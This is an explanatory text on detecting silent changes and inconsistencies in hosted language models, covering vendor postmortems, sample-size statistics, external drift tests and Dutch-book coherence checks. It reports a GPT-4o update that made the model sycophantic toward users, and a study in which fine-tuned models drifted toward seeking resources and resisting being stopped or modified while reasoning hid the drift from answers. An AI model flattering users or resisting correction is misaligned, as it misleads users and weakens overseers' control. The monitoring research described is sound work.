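A hospital that uses a large language model as a judge, or inside its triage assistant, may well rent a hosted model. The model runs on the vendor's servers and receives requests through an API, a connection between programs. The vendor can change the weights, software or hardware without telling the hospital. Vendors also break their models by accident and can take weeks to notice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two such incidents.

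### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One of them, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. After a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user who had reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made their reports look contradictory.

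A second bug began on 25 August, when a faulty setting on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. New code for choosing each token used a shortcut to find the most probable ones, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time,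 and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. Before releasing a change, it ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and gave the change to a small group first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked the increase to that day's routine traffic change. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

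### Three product changes in 2026

The next incident affected Claude Code and two related products in March and April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected. The faults were in the software and instructions around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Long waits had made the program seem frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered acceptable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

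On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had not caught the bug. It caused trouble only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

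On 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in its final answer. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. The three changes had looked to users like one broad and inconsistent decline because each affected different sessions at different times.

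Some customers reported a drop much larger than 3%. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security company TrustedSec, said a team there measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). The article gives no sample size, so this is weak evidence of how large the decline was. The figure also covers defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, which a benchmark score may not reflect.

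### How many questions a test needs

Anthropic does not say how many questions its evaluation had or what the original score was. Suppose the score fell from 70% to 67%, and that each version of the system answers its own random set of questions. The number of questions needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives 80% power. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% would take about 3,760 questions per version. With 500 questions per version, the test would have about an 18% chance of detecting that fall. With the 164 questions in the coding benchmark HumanEval, a score of 70% would have to fall by about 15 points before the test had 80% power.

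The routing bug was much harder to find in an overall score. Suppose it affected 0.8% of requests and caused half of those to fail. The overall success rate would fall from 70% to 69.6%, and detecting that drop would take about 207,000 questions per version. A team that ran 5,000 questions and saw no change would have almost no evidence that the bug was absent.

In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the same assumption gives a fall of 8 points. About 550 questions per version would have been enough to detect this, but only if they had been routed in the same way as customers' requests during that hour. Running more questions on a separate test server would not have helped.

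The formula also assumes that questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, checked this on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. Sticky routing creates similar groups, so twenty bad answers in one user's session are not twenty independent failures. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

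### Asking both versions the same questions

A paired comparison gives both versions the same questions and looks at where their results differ. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, then add no noise. If d is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right, and δ is the difference between their success rates, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ( d − δ² ) / δ²

Suppose the new prompt turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The score still falls by 3 points, as before, but d is only 7%, so the test needs about 600 questions instead of 3,760.

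Real updates can change many answers while changing the score much less. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The score fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. An unpaired test would need about 1,160 questions per version to detect a fall of that size, while a paired test would need at most about 540, and fewer if some of the changed answers were wrong both times.

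For the routing bug at 0.8% of requests, pairing could in theory reduce the number of questions needed from 207,000 to about 2,000, but only if every unaffected request gave the same result as before. Language models can answer the same question differently each time. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of survey questions, 2.8% of its answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. If 7% of benchmark results switched between right and wrong, the paired test would need about 36,000 questions.

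Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from randomness in a model's answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this noise is typically larger than the noise from which questions were chosen. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For a fault that affects requests at random, though, repetition reduces the number of questions needed but not the number of requests. Detecting the routing bug would take about 3,600 questions with ten answers each, still 36,000 requests to each version.

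Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, because the test then measures a different system from the one people use. Lowering the temperature can even make the scores more variable.

### Testing one slice at a time

Analyzing the results separately by server reduces the number of questions needed far more. If half of the requests sent to the wrong servers newly fail, the success rate there falls from 70% to 20%. The formula then gives about 12 questions from those servers and 12 from the others. It is only approximate for such small samples, but the number needed is still far below 207,000. The fault has a large effect on the wrong servers, but the overall score averages it with the 99.2% of requests that are unaffected.

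A vendor doesn't know in advance which servers will be faulty, so it could divide its tests among 20 groups of servers and apply a Bonferroni correction. Each group would then need about 23 questions. This works only if the engineers record which server answered each question and the grouping separates the faulty servers from the working ones.

Detecting the caching bug required separating results by type of session. A test that starts a new session for every task never leaves one idle for the hour needed to trigger the bug, so 207,000 tasks would be no more likely to reveal it than ten. Deliberately leaving one session idle and then resuming it for several turns could have revealed more, unless an internal experiment was hiding the bug.

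Changes in behaviour can also be concentrated in a few areas. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, but two parts of it did: whether the model sought extra resources for itself, and whether it accepted being stopped or modified. Because Kaplan had picked these two after seeing the results, the main experiment tested them with new questions. It also compared each model with itself, to check that the measured difference was zero when nothing had changed.

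One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. These were small models Kaplan had deliberately altered, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial ones. But Anthropic's change of default shows that vendors adjust reasoning in products already in use, and results from a test at high effort may not hold for the same model at medium effort or with reasoning off.

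### When the measured scores look good

An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. More test questions would not have prevented this failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

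Before the launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good scores, and it launched the new version. By Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

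People often enjoy being agreed with, so sycophancy could raise user ratings. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update, and no sample-size calculation can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block a launch over such concerns even when A/B results look good.

### Comparing samples of text from outside

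A customer knows much less than the vendor. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's status page notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the API and said that the company was investigating. As first posted, it gave no cause and no measure of how much worse the model was. Often there is no notice. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. It found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

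Customers can still compare a model's answers today with its answers last month. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The customer sends a fixed set of prompts many times, keeps the answers, and later repeats the process. The same test can compare a hosted model with a copy of its published weights. The statistic is maximum mean discrepancy, described earlier for input data, with a very simple measure of similarity:

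k(y, y′) = number of positions at which answers y and y′ have the same token

If each word is a token, "the patient is stable" and "the patient was stable" match at three of four positions. The measure compares only answers to the same prompt. As with input data, shuffling the old and new answers shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting watermarking (which hides a statistical pattern in the text) or quantization (which stores the weights at lower precision to save money). It was much weaker when the precision was only halved, from 32 bits to 16.

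In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's hosted version of a Meta Llama model. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differences were as large as those between two unrelated models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for an occasional check but expensive for a customer to repeat every hour.

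### Tracking log probabilities

Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These carry far more information than the chosen token, because a change that lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 75% will usually leave the answer as "yes".

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with its log probabilities. The values vary slightly even when the model is the same, because requests run on different hardware and alongside different requests from other customers. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests. If āᵢ is the average for token i before and b̄ᵢ the average after, and there are m tokens, the statistic is

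S = ( |ā₁ − b̄₁| + … + |āₘ − b̄ₘ| ) / m

For example, if three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 before, and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.3 after, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or 0.1. Shuffling the old and new requests again shows whether this is more than noise.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models (training them a little further), removing weights, or adding random noise. The table compares the method with model equality testing and 100 algebra questions from the benchmark MMLU. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one.

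| Method | AUROC | Cost of one round of requests an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one training example. It was less able to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, but each test in this comparison used ten requests before the change and ten after. Running the test every hour, with ten new requests each time, would cost about $1.40 a year.

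The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. The providers Lambda and Nebius would not give details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

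For this live monitoring, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule avoids many false alarms, but it would miss small changes like those in the laboratory test, so the count of 37 is weak evidence about the number of minor updates.

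The method also needs the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there.

### Prompts that leave a model undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap test that needs only the model's ordinary output. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most probable token. For most prompts, one token is much more probable than the others, so a small change to the weights doesn't affect the output. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the servers' arithmetic determine which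 one the model picks. Even a very small change to the model can break the tie, after which it picks the same token every time.

To find border inputs, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each border input as a reference. Later it sends these inputs again and checks whether the same set of tokens appears. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in 25% of cases (2 × (1/2)³), so testing one prompt three times would raise too many false alarms. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens on all five is only about 0.1%.

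The full method therefore uses five prompts with three answers each. For each prompt it calculates the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' shares, and it averages the five distances. If a prompt used to give "yes" and "no" equally often and now always gives "yes", its distance is 0.5.

This new test had an AUROC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine small models, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. Model equality testing had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 at $67. For models fine-tuned by a single step, the new test had an AUROC of 0.87.

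The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they had checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. An announcement by the provider Together AI explains one of them. It was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters. Eight changes in 23 days is a higher rate than log-probability tracking had found, but the two studies followed different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so this does not show that the newer method is more sensitive.

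Neither method would have helped much with Anthropic's faults. A customer who sent one request an hour during the early routing bug would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and averaging each day's results would have hidden the effect. In 2026, the API was unaffected, so monitoring it should have shown no change while Claude Code got worse. Customers could detect that decline only by testing Claude Code itself, on long sessions like their own.

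### A changed model may not be a worse one

All three outside methods test whether a model has changed, not whether its answers are right. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of models, their measure of distance between models explained only 39% of the variation in how much the pairs differed in coding performance (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both models were nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

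*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to check unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. It found that some services' answers differed from the official model's. It also cautions that passing the test does not certify that a service is honest, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

The 2023 study of ChatGPT became a well-known example of confusing change with decline. Its first version tested whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, and Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple …*, reported that accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. But all 500 numbers were prime, as the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite". The essay reports a further test on 500 composite numbers, which showed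 that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. By this account, accuracy fell because the model's default answer had changed, not because it had lost any ability.

Chen and colleagues' revised version used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The essay had found that the March version was only guessing, but the essay's test excluded composites with a factor below 30. The revised study drew composites at random, and more than nine in ten of those have such a factor. The March version could recognise easy cases, such as even numbers and multiples of five. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March, because it no longer worked through the problem step by step when asked to. It did perform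 worse on these prompts, but it might still have been able to do the task with a different one, so the essay's distinction between capability and behaviour still applies.

Whether GPT-4 got better or worse at coding depended on the measure. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers kept only the code, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. The June version was better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

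For some customers the first figure matters more. The triage assistant's software might accept only "yes" or "no" as the language model's answer to whether a letter mentions a blood thinner. If an update makes the model answer "Yes, the patient takes warfarin", the answer is correct and perhaps more helpful, but the software could reject it and leave the field blank.

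## How can one model's beliefs be checked against each other?

The triage assistant gave the woman with the head injury a 30% chance of needing a bed and an 80% chance of being able to go home. These add up to 110%, so the hospital can tell immediately, without waiting to see where she spends the night, that at least one of them has to change.

The answers to related questions constrain each other, so we can detect some errors without labels. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using these constraints to evaluate models on questions whose answers nobody can check, and found that GPT-4 violated even simple constraints. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to forecasts, whose correct answers may not be known for years.

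### Rules that link answers

Let p(A) be the probability that a model states for A. Paleka and colleagues used ten rules, including these four.

| Rule | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 30% for needing a bed requires 70% for not needing one |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) whenever A implies B | Intensive care requires a bed, so it can't be more probable than a bed |
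| Conjunction | p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | 60% for pneumonia and 70% for a bed put "both" between 30% and 60% |
| Conditional probability | p(A) · p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 40% for pneumonia, and 50% for a bed if she has it, make "both" 20% |

Negation and conditional probability fix the missing number exactly. Consequence and conjunction leave a range, so quite poor answers can satisfy them.

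Checking two answers at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose every patient goes home, to a ward or to intensive care, and the model gives each outcome a probability of 40% for one patient. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but all three add up to 120%.

### De Finetti's theorem and the largest guaranteed profit

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that covers every conflict of this kind. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, puts it as an equivalence. For a finite list of events with stated probabilities, these two conditions always hold or fail together:

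1. No Dutch book exists. That is, no set of bets at the stated probabilities makes a profit in every possible outcome.
2. Some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability.

Therefore, if no Dutch book exists against a model's answers, no other check of those answers can find a violation of the probability axioms.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measurement. They list the finest outcomes that the events can tell apart, and set M_ij to 1 if event i happens in outcome j and to 0 otherwise. A bet of size b_i on event i costs b_i · p_i and pays b_i if the event happens. A negative b_i is a bet against the event. The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee is

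ℓ(p) = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ_i b_i · (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The inner minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum is the best such result the bettor can get by choosing the bets. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. Finding the best bets is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

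In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model predicted a share's next-day return, in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow range for a total of (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3, or 0.2611, and sells a third of a unit of the wide range for 0.8167 / 3, or 0.2722. The difference is 0.0111. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the narrow bets pays a third of a unit, which covers what the bettor owes. If it falls outside, nobody pays anything. The bettor therefore keeps the 0.0111 per unit staked in either case.

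The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising the answers for both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the answer for the wide one by the same amount makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would. For the woman with the head injury, the number is 0.05, because lowering each answer by 5 percentage points brings the total to 100%.

Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores can be compared only if they come from the same set of questions. Large sets are also hard to check, since even twenty unrelated yes-or-no facts have over a million possible combinations. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. Checks limited to small groups of statements stay manageable.

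### A hundredfold spread between models

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next one. They did this for 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date in late 2025. Four ranges of return can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones, and the researchers asked each question in a separate session. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

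The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, nearly a hundredfold difference. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (average squared errors) between 0.197 and 0.216 for all 15 models.

The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-120B with seven notes that should have made no difference, adding each one to all 14 questions. The notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention of a phone battery at 70%. Most of them significantly increased incoherence, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

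A note that only changed the model's view of the share would not have this effect, because a changed view can still be coherent. The answers have to shift inconsistently. For example, if the gut feeling pulls every answer towards 70%, it raises the probabilities the model gives to both "the return will be positive" and "the return will be negative".

Asking all 14 questions in one request brought the profit close to zero. A hospital that tested its assistant this way would overestimate how consistent the assistant's answers are in use, because its nurses ask one question at a time.

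### Does coherence track accuracy?

Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score across the 15 models was 0.91. Some models had training data from after the forecast dates, which may have improved their accuracy scores. More capable models may also be both more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other.

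Paleka and colleagues found a less regular pattern two years earlier. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, groups of linked questions about real events that had since been decided. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. The table shows how closely each kind of inconsistency followed the Brier score across the forecasters, where 1 is a perfect match.

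| Rule | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On news questions, the models that broke the negation rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Some rules reveal little because a forecaster can satisfy them without giving any information. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation, consequence and conjunction rules. It breaks the conditional probability rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

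For comparison, errors on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The combined consistency score's correlations were only a little higher. A second inconsistency score, which measures how many standard deviations the answers are from a consistent set, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

The scoring method also affects which inconsistencies look serious. A model's answers to a question and its negation should total 100%, and answers of 50% and 60% miss that by 10 points, as do answers of 89% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues' main measure is the profit a bettor could make from the inconsistency, in a market where the same error loses more money when the price is near 0 or 1. By their formula, the profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. This weighting suits a hospital, where the difference between a 1% and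 an 11% chance of a brain bleed matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are correlated. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster around GPT-4o-mini that wrote related questions, collected the model's answers and adjusted them until they were consistent with each other. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. These were preliminary runs with one small model, but the arithmetic also suggests that there was little to gain.

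The woman's two answers amount to a 30% and a 20% chance of needing a bed, so the natural repair is 25%. If she does need one, the squared errors of the original answers are 0.49 and 0.64, with an average of 0.565, and the repaired answer's is 0.5625. The improvement is 0.0025, and it would be the same if she went home. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give the general formula:

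improvement in average squared error = δ² / 4

where δ is the amount by which the two answers miss a total of 1. Repair always helps on average over the two wordings, but a gap of 10 points costs only 0.0025, when typical Brier scores in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment were around 0.2. The repaired answer can also be worse than one of the originals. Here, 30% would have been the best answer if she needed the bed.

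### Contradictions among factual answers

Many of the assistant's beliefs are plain statements, such as "takes warfarin". Suppose the hospital has a rule that anyone with a head injury who takes a blood thinner must have a scan before going home. The language model gives three separate answers: the woman has a head injury, she takes a blood thinner, and she can go home without a scan. Together the three answers contradict the rule, although any two of them are compatible with it.

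A SAT solver can find such conflicts. This program determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) used solvers to check answers about 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access rules. Each file came with groups of about five linked questions, and for each question the model had to label a statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown.

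After each answer, the model translates it into a formula, and the solver checks whether the formula is consistent with the case file and the earlier answers. If they conflict, the solver identifies a group of answers that cannot all be true. The model then receives this group and revises its answer. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

| Method | Correct answers | Groups of answers without a contradiction |
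|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 80% | 56% |
| Majority vote over 20 answers | 86% | 63% |
| Solver check and revision | 85% | 94% |

Across the five models that Salla and colleagues tested most fully, the share of groups without a contradiction rose from 52% to 91%, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 81%. Voting gave the most accurate answers for DeepSeek-R1 but left contradictions in more than a third of the groups, because it decides each question separately.

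The translation into formulas is a weak point. In a manual check, about 93% of translations were right. If errors are independent, all five translations in a typical group are right only about 70% of the time. When a translation fails, the system falls back to "unknown", which cannot contradict any other answer. More "unknown" answers could therefore have inflated the scores, but their share barely changed.

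The repair also tends to keep earlier answers and change the newest one. If the first answer was wrong, the repair may change later ones to match it. In a hospital, it may be safer to show a nurse the conflicting answers than to resolve the conflict automatically.

### Testing statements against their opposites

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined the simplest rule, negation, in more detail. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, only one of them correct. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

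Qwen's probabilities were measured in two ways: from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its reply, and by asking it to write the probability down. The last column counts the pairs in which a statement and its opposite both got probabilities above 50% or both got probabilities below it. A system acting on those answers would accept both statements or reject both.

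| System | Average miss from a total of 1 | Average total | Pairs on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 32 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 57 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 200 |

Jev did best, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so software that treated them as a distribution would overcount. Its misses were largest when its answers were near 50%, averaging 0.142 for answers within 20 points of 50% and 0.018 for those at least 40 points away.

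Qwen ran with its reasoning turned off, and stronger models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

Imel and Qi tested three small open models on miniature worlds with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Asking about both colours avoids the word "not", which language models can misread. All three models still gave pairs of probabilities that did not add up to 1, although 215 of Qwen3-4B's 288 pairs added up exactly when the models could see evidence of what had happened. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B had to update its probability after seeing other agents' reports, and its answers to a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average.

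### Are the answers beliefs at all?

These answers count as beliefs in the plain sense used so far. It is harder to tell whether a model's various answers all come from one underlying estimate. If they don't, a consistency check may measure the effect of how the questions are asked more than any estimate the model holds.

Andrews and Sarkar leave open whether a model's responses reflect internal beliefs, and treat coherence as a property of the responses. Imel and Qi also warn against reading the numbers as internal beliefs without further evidence. Li and colleagues' results support that caution, since the two ways of reading the same Qwen model produced errors in opposite directions. However, Smolin and Wilder found that for the most capable models, a single number predicted answers to many different prompts. The hospital can avoid part of the problem by testing the exact output its software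 uses.

A model might break the negation rule only because any change in wording shifts its answers. Li and colleagues had no ordinary paraphrases for comparison, and Jev's answers differed by 0.060 between two descriptions of the same event, almost as much as its average miss of 0.064. Imel and Qi did include paraphrases, and found that switching to the opposite claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as rewording the same claim did. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain their results.

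Dragonevskiy argues that a language model's answers depend on wording partly because of how such models learn. Suppose half of the training texts come from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A question in one style might then have a 60% chance of coming from the first group, and a question in the other style a 40% chance. A model that predicts the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% in one style and 40% in the other. If the model traded bets at these probabilities, someone could buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell it back at 0.6, and make 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

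Style is evidence about the author, so one could object that the model has made no mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The model is good at predicting what people write, but the hospital needs an estimate of what is wrong with the patient. More training text of the same kind would not solve this problem.

Sampling noise alone can make a model's probabilities for a question and its opposite fail to add up to 100%. Suppose the model answers each independently, with an equal chance of saying 20% or 80%. Its average answers are 50% and 50%, which is consistent, but the sum of a single pair is off by 30 percentage points on average.

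Noise does not explain most of the results above. Jev's variation between repeats would produce an average miss of 0.013, a fifth of the average Li and colleagues observed. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repeats, so averaging them helped only a little. Imel and Qi asked each question 80 times, and the discrepancy remained in the averages.

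Averaging also has a drawback as a test, because a triage nurse sees only one answer and nobody uses a system that averages 80. It makes sense to report results for both single answers and the average. A large gap between the two is a reason to collect more samples, but a discrepancy that persists in the average is not.

Researchers can also check a model's beliefs by examining its internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, instead of its answers. They train a small model, called a probe, to read a property from these activations, such as whether a statement is true. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labeled examples by using the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1.

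Probes can detect changes that don't show in a model's answers. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, Kaplan read the models' activations along directions linked to particular traits. In the model whose reasoning kept the effect of harmful advice out of its answers, these readings still moved steadily as the share of harmful advice in the training data rose. Kaplan measured traits, not factual beliefs, but a model's beliefs could similarly change without its answers showing it.

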